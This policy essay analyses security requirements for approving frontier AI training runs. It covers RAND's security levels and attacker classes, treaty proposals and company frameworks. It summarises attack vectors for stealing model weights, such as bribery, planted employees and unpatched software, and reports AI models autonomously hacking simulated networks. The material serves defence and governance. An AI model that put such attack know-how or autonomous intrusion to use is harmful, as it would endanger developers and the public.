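# Judging Model Weight Security Plans Before Approving a Frontier AI Training Run

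## What a security condition on training approval would protect, and who proposes it

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would require a developer to get permission before starting a frontier training run, meaning a run intended to produce a model at least as strong as the best existing ones. In the international version, a body set up by treaty would grant or refuse permission. The developer (the applicant) would have to satisfy that body (the reviewer) on several points, including security. It would have to show that it can stop thieves, including foreign intelligence services, from copying the model or the methods behind it.

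No international body licenses AI training, so anyone judging the idea has to rely on written proposals and on what national governments and companies already do.

### What there is to steal

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training software adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, the American research institute RAND defined them as "all learnable parameters derived by training the model on massive datasets". The weights are the product of the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, so a thief who copies the file gets the benefit of that spending without paying for it.

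A developer may not notice that its model weights have been copied, because the original stays in place, and it cannot take the copy back. A developer that catches a customer misusing its model can close the account, because the model runs on machines the developer controls. Someone who has the weights can run the model on other machines without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can remove much of the caution built into the model with a little further training. A court order or a software update will not reach a copy on a foreign government's computers, and that copy can be copied again within a day.

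Using the stolen file also takes far less computation than making it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one), while running the finished model takes about two. For a model with N weights, training on D tokens therefore takes 6ND operations and producing T tokens takes 2NT, so the ratio of running to training is T/(3D), whatever the model's size. If the developer trained on 20 trillion tokens, a thief who generates a billion tokens, the length of several thousand novels, does about one sixty-thousandth of the computation that training took. The rule is crude and leaves out the developer's failed experiments and the thief's electricity bills, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

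A thief could run a stolen frontier model on far less hardware than its developer needed to train it. A hypothetical model might have 2 terabytes of weights. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the weights and 32 would leave some room to work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000, so 32 would cost the thief roughly $1 million. Training at the frontier takes thousands of chips, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the largest runs soon to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions.

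The condition would cover algorithmic secrets as well as weights. These secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models stronger. A separate RAND report, which calls them algorithmic insights, equates recent progress in algorithms with a roughly threefold gain in effective computing power each year. At that rate, two years of progress let a developer do with one chip what once took nine. Researchers publish much of this work, so a thief would gain only the secret part, but RAND thinks that theft or leakage could still save an adversary years. Stolen methods help with every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide a single model that becomes outdated. Methods are also harder to secure than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

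Toner (2026) testified to the United States Senate Judiciary Committee in April that American AI companies are vulnerable to intrusions and insiders, which could give Chinese companies their models, algorithmic secrets, training data and hardware designs. Toner warned against attributing Chinese advances only to theft, because Chinese scientists and engineers are inventive themselves. The testimony also covered distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Physical security does little to prevent distillation, because the rival can collect the answers as an ordinary customer.

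### Why a reviewer would look at security before training

A rule of approval before training bars a developer from starting a run until a regulator agrees. It is stricter than notification, which only requires the developer to announce its plans, and it applies earlier than approval before release, when the regulator examines a finished model. Belfield compares it to the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, such schemes usually select runs by the amount of computation they would use. When Belfield wrote, the emerging threshold was 10^26 operations.

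Security belongs in the approval decision because the weights become worth stealing during the run. Training software saves them at intervals, in files called checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Early checkpoints are nearly worthless, but late ones are close to the finished model and sit on the same machines, with the same physical security and staff access. Developers may not know at that stage what the model can do. Belfield observes that this often becomes clear only after training or release, and calls the situation untenable when somebody could steal the model.

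Protection also takes time to build. Walls, guarded entrances and separate networks belong in the design of a data hall, and an applicant that rents its hall may have no right to change them. Staff need vetting before they get access to the machines. Chips may take the longest to secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that if existing AI chips have flaws nobody can repair, several years could pass before one country could test another's model on such hardware with high confidence that nothing leaked. The paper lists weight protection among the work that must start early, and RAND called in 2024 for the investment to begin "today".

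The invented applicant has evidence for SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels, but the reviewer has asked for SL4. Discovering that gap before the run would mean delay and expense. If the reviewer discovered it halfway through, they would have to choose between stopping thousands of rented chips and leaving a partly trained model behind defences already found too weak.

### The international proposals

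Belfield gives the fullest outline of how such a condition might develop from national law. In the first phase, developers would submit a risk assessment before a frontier training run. It would likely include "details about information security" along with evidence of expected capabilities and plans for testing. Regulators could later turn the assessment into an approval requirement and block runs whose risks they found unacceptable.

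The second phase is headed "Better cybersecurity, physical security and personnel security", but it would only require companies to inform the government about the physical and cyber protections they use to keep the training process intact and "to protect model weights from theft". Companies would not have to meet a set standard, though the protections "could become more codified and stricter" as models improve. Belfield mentions RAND's security levels as a possible benchmark, reports that no company met SL3 at the time of writing in 2024, and expects that companies aiming for the top two levels may need help from their own state's intelligence and security agencies. The passage doesn't address personnel security separately, although vetting is one of the slowest measures to arrange.

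An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor these national rules. States without a regime certified by the agency could not import advanced chips. National regulators would decide on individual training runs, and the agency would certify the regulators. The agency would therefore not have to read every applicant's security plan, but one lenient certified regulator could expose a model whose theft would have consequences worldwide. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. Part of the scheme extended reporting duties from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since repealed.

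The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction, proposes a very different treaty. Its draft, by Scher and colleagues, would create a coalition led by the United States and China that prohibits all training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit. The coalition would therefore approve only small runs, and would refuse the invented applicant however good its security was.

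The reasoning behind the ban still bears on weight security. Scher and colleagues argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as further training, and that controls on use are more intrusive. They would rather halt training before there is a dangerous model to steal. Their possible conditions for ending the halt include strong controls on proliferation, which a state probably could not demonstrate if its developers' weights were easy to steal. The draft agreement also gives inspectors continuing physical access to chips, and Scher and colleagues admit that verification might leak sensitive information. They say the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

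### Why a treaty on use needs weights that stay put

The strongest international case for the condition rests on verifying agreements between states much more than on protecting a company's investment. Suppose two states agree that nobody will use a certain model to design weapons, or that a given safeguard will run whenever the model runs. Scher and Thiergart point out that checking such a promise requires knowing about every running copy and proving that each known copy has the agreed oversight. If even one copy is stolen, inspectors can't verify the promise, even if they monitor all the others perfectly.

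They consider several ways to keep track of copies. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can read them, but those chips may not withstand a capable attacker. It could keep one indispensable piece of the model in a monitored centre and let the rest run anywhere, but this would work only if nobody could reconstruct the missing piece, a condition that is hard to meet. Governments could try to put controls on nearly all the world's AI chips, though some chips would probably escape them. They think the most promising option is to hold the weights in a few monitored locations, under security strict enough that the weights cannot leave.

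Ordinary corporate security guards a company's weights against outsiders and disloyal employees. Scher and Thiergart want protection that also holds if the developer itself cheats, for instance by sending a copy to an undeclared site at its government's request, and that the other side can confirm. A company with excellent defences could still fall short if its chief executive can order a copy made or if no foreign inspector is allowed to see how the defences work. The arrangement would also have a commercial drawback, since developers like to serve popular models from many data centres. It offers no protection for a model whose developer publishes the weights.

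Scher and Thiergart also describe how good weight security could make a treaty less necessary. If export controls on chips and very strong protection of weights preserved the American lead, the US government could govern frontier development through domestic law, at least for a while. A government might therefore want the security condition even if it did not want the treaty.

### The nearest arrangements in the United States

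The US government has so far come closest to licensing AI models when they are released. On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on AI that disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later the Department of Commerce applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which forced their removal from public access. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most capable models, but it declined to publish the text.

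This sequence comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration. The article argues that the steps together create a licence, though no single step does, because a company that has watched the government take a competitor's models off the market will not treat the next request as optional. The administration can reply that, under the text of its own order, no American developer needs a licence. The critics have the stronger case about what happened in practice, at least for that summer, although they concede that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

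The framework is a weak precedent for a condition on training, whichever side is right. In the Center for American Progress' account, each intervention came after the model existed, when its weights had already been open to theft for months. While the framework's text stayed secret, outsiders could not tell whether it covered weight security.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal for American legislation, would require frontier developers to secure their "whole development environment" against internal and external threats, share details of their security measures with a designated agency on request, and test their defences regularly. However, it would let the government block only the deployment of a model, so weak security would not stop a training run.

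Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier. Weight security is not one of the five, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the plan's call for "strong security to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets". Amodei pairs this with export controls to keep domestic regulation from helping China. He would also let the government block training or deployment past certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week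 delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power and suggests that a federal standards centre could decide when a pause is due. This is close to a security condition on training, but a legislator would still have to settle whether "security" means guarding the weights, preventing misuse of the model, or both.

Anthropic has applied something like this condition to itself. Stanton reports that it delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, partly for "time to improve the security guarding its model weights". Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic itself will judge whether its progress by January is satisfactory, and will wait longer if it is not.

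The main objection to making such a condition law is that it could entrench the firms and states already ahead, because they can best afford protection against foreign intelligence services. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made the related complaint that the company proposing the rules was the one winning the race. That complaint was about Amodei's earlier plan for slowing AI, not weight security in particular.

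## The five security levels and the attackers they are defined against

A reviewer who demands protection against theft first has to specify the attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that supplied the definition of weights above, sets out five classes of attacker and five matching levels of security. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the three lowest classes to model crimes committed with AI, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws on all five to sort the people who might misuse a downloadable model. Developers use the levels too, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise of security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2".

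### The attackers

RAND's classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, describe what an attacker brings to a single operation. The figures are rough upper limits, and each class includes the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Existing advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
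| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; insiders have less money and skill but real access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
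| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them, so the same intelligence service can appear in both OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A company protected against OC4 should withstand such a service's routine operations, but may not if it becomes one of the service's few top priorities.

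The gap in capability between criminals and states is wider than the gap in their budgets. An OC4 operation has only ten times the money of an OC3 one, but the state behind it also has legal cover for its agents, access to communication networks and tools it has already paid for. Nevo and colleagues note that one more attack with existing tools costs such a state far less than developing the tools did. Most of their analysis assumes that the thief is a foreign government. They warn that protection will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets, and an international reviewer can expect applications from such countries.

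### How RAND built the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security; six government and six industry security specialists; four independent AI experts; and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published cases, it compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights or get closer to them. They fall into nine categories, ranging from running unauthorised code to entering the building and recruiting staff. RAND listed a vector if it found a successful real-world case, if most experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that remain secret.

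The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20%, a score of 3 for 40 to 60%, and a score of 5 for more than 80%. Three rows give an idea of the results:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw that already has a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
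| Getting an agent hired by the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Even an amateur has a fair chance against a company that neglects its software updates, but bribery requires an organised group. The experts thought criminals would rarely succeed in getting an agent hired, an ordinary state operation would succeed about half the time, and a top-priority state operation would probably succeed.

RAND first listed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it counters, so precautions against planted employees begin at SL4. It then revised the lists with the experts, partly so that a second defence would remain if one failed.

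This table doesn't show the risk to a well-defended applicant. The scores assume an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when several steps remain. They are also rounded summaries of opinion, not mathematical averages. RAND calls them a "conceptual 'center of mass'".

### What each level adds

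SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of competent ordinary practice. RAND defines an SL1 system as one that "can likely thwart amateur attempts". At SL1, the company uses reputable cloud services, updates its software fairly often, asks for a second proof of identity at login and records who opens sensitive files. SL2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. At SL2 the company also keeps the weights only on servers, monitors the copies, guards the data centre and has outsiders review its security. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

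The invented applicant has evidence for SL3, which describes a system that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Its designers must assume that the attacker already has a foothold, perhaps as an employee or through a software flaw that nobody else knows about. The company therefore lets fewer people work with the weights and gives them a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. Guards sweep the premises for intruders, and staff search for unauthorised devices. An elite outside team with access to designs and code runs red-team exercises that include insider attacks. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security, so that a thief who defeats one still faces the other.

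An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". At the critical points, RAND no longer relies on software assurances or general-purpose hardware. Specialised hardware must handle every outside connection to the weights and cap the rate at which data can leave, which slows theft because the file is so large. Confidential computing, a chip feature, protects the weights while the chip works on them. The storage needs protection against eavesdropping and the simplest methods of reading a machine's stray electromagnetic signals.

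At SL4, the company also vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and gives its security team the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want. The team needs experience with intelligence agencies and must be able to find unknown software flaws itself. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

At SL5 it rises to eight. Apart from copies in production use, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, and nobody approaches them unsupervised. Hardware and software come from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers, and protection must match what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve this, though a draft standard for SL5 now exists. The definition of SL5 is also more guarded, requiring a system that "could plausibly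 be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations, so a reviewer who demands SL5 gets a weaker assurance, though against a much stronger attacker.

### Where defence against states begins

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most to a reviewer worried mainly about theft by governments, because RAND did not design the lower levels to stop them. In RAND's table, nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. They include planting employees, getting past physical access controls and reading stray signals. (RAND counts eight such vectors in its text and "about a dozen" in its summary, which suggests the scores are only rough.) States also succeed more reliably with the methods they share with criminals. The experts gave OC3 attackers the top score on two vectors, OC4 attackers on nine and OC5 attackers on 20.

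A company can do much of the work for SL3 by reorganising access and supervising staff, but SL4 may require changes to the data centre, which the invented applicant only leases. RAND stresses that investing against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, since a thief needs only one open route, so the applicant cannot offer excellent software security in place of precautions against planted employees. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before investing in the next, but to start early on the slow measures if they must move up several levels within a few years.

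The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about whether capping the output rate would help at all.

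Secrecy makes these disputes hard to settle. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The reviewer therefore has the least evidence about well-resourced states, which are the attackers it most needs to understand.

### The scale as a legal standard

RAND describes its lists of measures for the five levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about RAND's newer, parallel scale for algorithmic secrets.

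The word "likely" would be too vague for a licence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that RAND gives numbers for the attackers but not for the chance of stopping them. That chance matters because a state can try repeatedly. If a defence stops each operation with probability p, and there are n operations in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − pⁿ. With ten operations a year, a defence that has a 90% chance of stopping each one has about a 65% chance of losing the weights within the year. At 99%, the chance of losing them is about 10%. An applicant could fairly call either defence "likely" to thwart an attack. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice both attackers and defenders learn from failed attempts, so these figures only illustrate how wide a range of risk "likely" can cover.

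Assigning a level therefore means judging whether the defences would probably succeed against an attacker, and two competent assessors could disagree on the same evidence. If a licence specified only "SL4", somebody would have to settle that disagreement after the applicant had spent its money.

### Prescribing controls or results

A legislator could use RAND's scale to require a result, such as SL4's resistance to most OC4 operations, or to require the specific controls listed for that level. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how both kinds of rule worked in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards.

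The payment card industry prescribes controls in detail, including maps of where card data flows and specific tests. This suits an industry whose members handle similar data in similar ways. Clear rules are also easier to follow and enforce. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the rules for contractors holding classified information were easier to comply with because they were so unambiguous. But firms may complete the checklist and assume they are secure. Some scanning tools used to verify compliance with the card rules also missed known flaws, and firms with serious weaknesses received certificates.

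The American programme for high-risk chemical facilities set 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and let each facility propose how to meet them. A university, for example, could secure only the building where it kept dangerous chemicals and leave the rest of its campus unfenced. But this flexibility also lets a firm spend too little on security, so a regulator has to approve each plan, and approval depends on an assessor's opinion of what is enough. Flexible rules can still become outdated. An independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023.

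Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on actual security to say which approach protects best. But some of the objections to prescribing results are weaker for frontier AI. American health privacy rules cover more than one million organisations, too many for a regulator to read each one's plan, and many are small practices that struggle to assess their own risks. Few companies attempt frontier training runs, and those that do can afford security staff.

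Because a theft of weights may go unnoticed, a reviewer cannot treat a clean record as proof that the required result has been achieved. That favours combining a required result with required controls, as Mitch and colleagues also suggest for a government-run AI regime. The law could make resistance to OC4 the test and add a short list of mandatory controls. For everything else, it could copy the payment card industry, which accepts an alternative control if the firm shows that it meets the same objective.

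### How the levels age

Any list of controls protects less as attackers improve, and AI is quickly making attackers more capable. RAND measured attackers by their people, time and money, but an attacker can mount a stronger attack on the same budget when an AI system does the work of a skilled intruder.

The clearest evidence so far comes from the British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network. It has stronger security controls than the earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that this model succeeded in 12 of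 12 runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A company at SL3 would have staff and automated alarms to detect intruders, so the result does not show that anyone could steal weights from such a company for $168.

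The pace of change is harder to discount. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish a smaller, weakly defended network, in three of ten attempts. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". In February the institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, and a year could easily pass between an application and a finished model.

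The median cost is also well below the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur. In 2024, RAND's experts gave amateurs the lowest score for finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws, and RAND did not include this vector among the seven whose nature it said might change very rapidly. OpenAI has since written that it cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold, which a model can reach by finding and exploiting such flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security testing firm led by one of the RAND report's co-authors, reports more mixed results. On real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the "Elite" category.

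How wrong RAND's scores now are depends partly on who can get a model like this without its safeguards. Attackers can remove the safeguards from models whose weights are public. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, recent open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, a narrower gap than through most of 2025. The institute cautions that this lag does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

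AI will probably weaken some of the scale's defences faster than others. Six of the nine vectors that RAND's table reserves for states are human or physical, including planted employees, pressure on organisations and armed break-ins. A cheap hacking tool does not give a criminal gang legal cover or a network of agents. Software defences are more exposed, although defenders can use the same AI models to look for their own mistakes, as the AI Security Institute's engineers did with their research platform. An applicant that kept every SL3 control exactly as RAND listed it in 2024 could still fall below SL3, because the level is defined by the attackers it should stop and those attackers now have better tools.

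## Choosing the required level before the model exists

The right level of protection depends on what a thief could do with the model, but the reviewer has to choose the level before anyone can test it. If the level is too low, a foreign intelligence service may get a dangerous model. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and most of the damage would fall on people who had no part in the decision. If the level is too high, the applicant wastes money and loses time to competitors, but it can drop the needless precautions later.

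A reviewer could base the required security level on the planned computing power or on a forecast of the model's abilities, or could demand a high level from everyone and relax it after testing.

### Planned computing power

Suppose the rule requires SL4 for any run above 10^26 operations, the threshold Belfield saw emerging in 2024. The invented applicant's model has 2 terabytes of weights, which is a trillion weights at two bytes each. If the applicant trains on 20 trillion tokens, the 6ND formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the run needs SL4. The reviewer can calculate this on the day the application arrives and check it later against the number of chips and hours used.

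But many large models use only some of their weights for each token. If this one used a tenth of its weights, training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations and the rule would not apply to the applicant, even though a thief could still copy 2 terabytes of weights.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. If better algorithms triple effective computing power each year, as RAND estimates, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when the rule was written could be matched with about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. The rule would therefore be most lenient towards developers with the best algorithmic secrets, who have the most to lose to a thief. The public would bear the resulting risk, and developers of large but mediocre models would pay for protection they did not need.

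### Forecast capability

A forecast would base the required level on the danger itself, with the applicant predicting how much its model could help with, say, hacking or weapons. Developers have trouble making such predictions. Anthropic's first safety policy called for tests with enough margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log of policy changes that a 2024 review found one set of tests had not been designed to establish that margin, and that the company's techniques could not predict it confidently anyway.

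Measuring a finished model is getting harder too. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic's task-based tests no longer captured the gains from one model to the next.

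The reviewer can still use an uncertain forecast if it decides beforehand how likely a dangerous model must be to justify requiring SL4. Let p be the chance that the model turns out dangerous, q the amount by which SL4 reduces the chance of theft, H the harm from a theft and C the extra cost of SL4. SL4 is worth buying when p × q × H is greater than C. With invented figures of $300 million for C and 0.3 for q, SL4 is justified when p is above 10% if the harm is $10 billion, or above 1% if it is $100 billion. An applicant that counted only its own losses, say $1 billion, would not gain from SL4 even if the model were certain to be dangerous.

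The applicant therefore has a reason to forecast low, and it knows more about the model than the reviewer does. If the forecast is too low, the public bears the consequences.

### A high level by default

The reviewer could instead require SL4 for every frontier training run at the start and let the applicant request a lower level once tests show that the model is fairly harmless. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger tier of protection without having established that the model needed it.

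Under this rule, the applicant bears the burden of error, which is heaviest for small developers and for those whose models fall short of expectations. Relaxing the level afterwards would help less than it might seem, because the invented applicant would already have paid for changes to the leased hall, special hardware and staff vetting. It would mainly gain convenience, such as being able to let more researchers work near the weights or serve the model from more data centres.

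Relaxing the required level is risky because tests can miss a model's abilities. Anthropic's 2024 review also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. If the reviewer relaxed the level based on such tests and the weights were then copied to a dozen data centres, tightening it again would mean securing each data centre or removing the weights from it.

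A high default still seems the best of the three rules, with computing power determining which runs it covers. A worrying forecast could extend the default to a smaller run or raise the required level further, but the applicant's own prediction that its model will be harmless should not lower the level. The hypothetical applicant would also have to meet SL4 under this approach.

### How companies and the EU match security to capability

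The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its security tiers to RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Under that scheme, the hypothetical applicant would need SL4 only if its model might automate AI research.

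OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used two capability thresholds. A model that reached "High" needed a corresponding set of security controls. If a model reached "Critical", OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified a stricter standard. According to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI has also said, more cautiously, that it could not rule this out.

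Meta's February 2025 framework restricted access to its riskiest models and promised to protect them from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, but it didn't specify which attackers the security should stop. xAI's August 2025 framework set a single standard of security, sufficient to stop a motivated thief who was not working for a state. Companies revise these documents often, so a licence that relied on one would have to specify the version.

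Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop, but the Code doesn't prescribe a RAND level. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, and it must reflect the model's current and expected capabilities. This is a forecast rule, but the developer makes the forecast, so one that doesn't expect state-level attackers can leave them out. Signatories may also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable. The Code doesn't settle how much access insiders might have, a question that has mattered a great deal at Anthropic.

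### How Anthropic's bar moved

Anthropic calls its tiers AI Safety Levels. Its strongest models fall under ASL-3, which is not the same as RAND's SL3. The company aims to keep these models' weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. Until May 2025, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from that aim. On 14 May, in what it describes as a minor revision, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

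Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes the revision look less minor. It defines a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition depends on access regardless of skill, so Anthropic excluded the people a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so ASL-3 demands less than SL3 on this point.

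The February report also excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can devise new attacks. Anthropic writes that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

That report accompanied a complete rewrite of the policy. Anthropic had found its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid". The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the industry recommendations include protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and refer to RAND's SL4. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now publishes a security roadmap of what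 it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals", on which it will grade itself.

An unofficial summary, *responsible scaling policy v3*, gives Anthropic's reasons. Capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than the company expected, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the higher tiers alone. Anthropic also cited RAND's view that strong protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. RAND was describing SL5, so its view supports Anthropic's reluctance to promise SL5 but does little to excuse falling short of SL4. The argument about acting alone is also weaker for insider threats than for state threats, because a company can supervise its own staff without waiting for rivals or a government.

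Anthropic published a second *Risk Report* in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, reports that the company again puts sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks out of scope, and says that no frontier developer, itself included, is currently secure against them. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, partly because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and expects theft to become more attractive as developers close off legitimate access and distillation. The public version lists ten security controls but redacts caveats on six without identifying which.

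Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the disclosures but objects to the scope. The report covers an internal model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic had released by then, and Mowshowitz writes that its theft would be "extremely bad". Anthropic does not plan to release it, so a security rule that applied only at release would never cover it. Mowshowitz also argues that companies adjust safety thresholds too easily when a model is about to cross them, which defeats the purpose of agreeing on them in advance. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company misses even its narrower target, though this depends partly on how one counts the cloud hosts' staff.

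The *Financial Times* has since reported a similar gap at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December it cited security reviews that found both companies highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both at or just below SL3. If they are right, the invented applicant already matches or exceeds the two leading developers, and the reviewer is asking it for a security level neither has reached.

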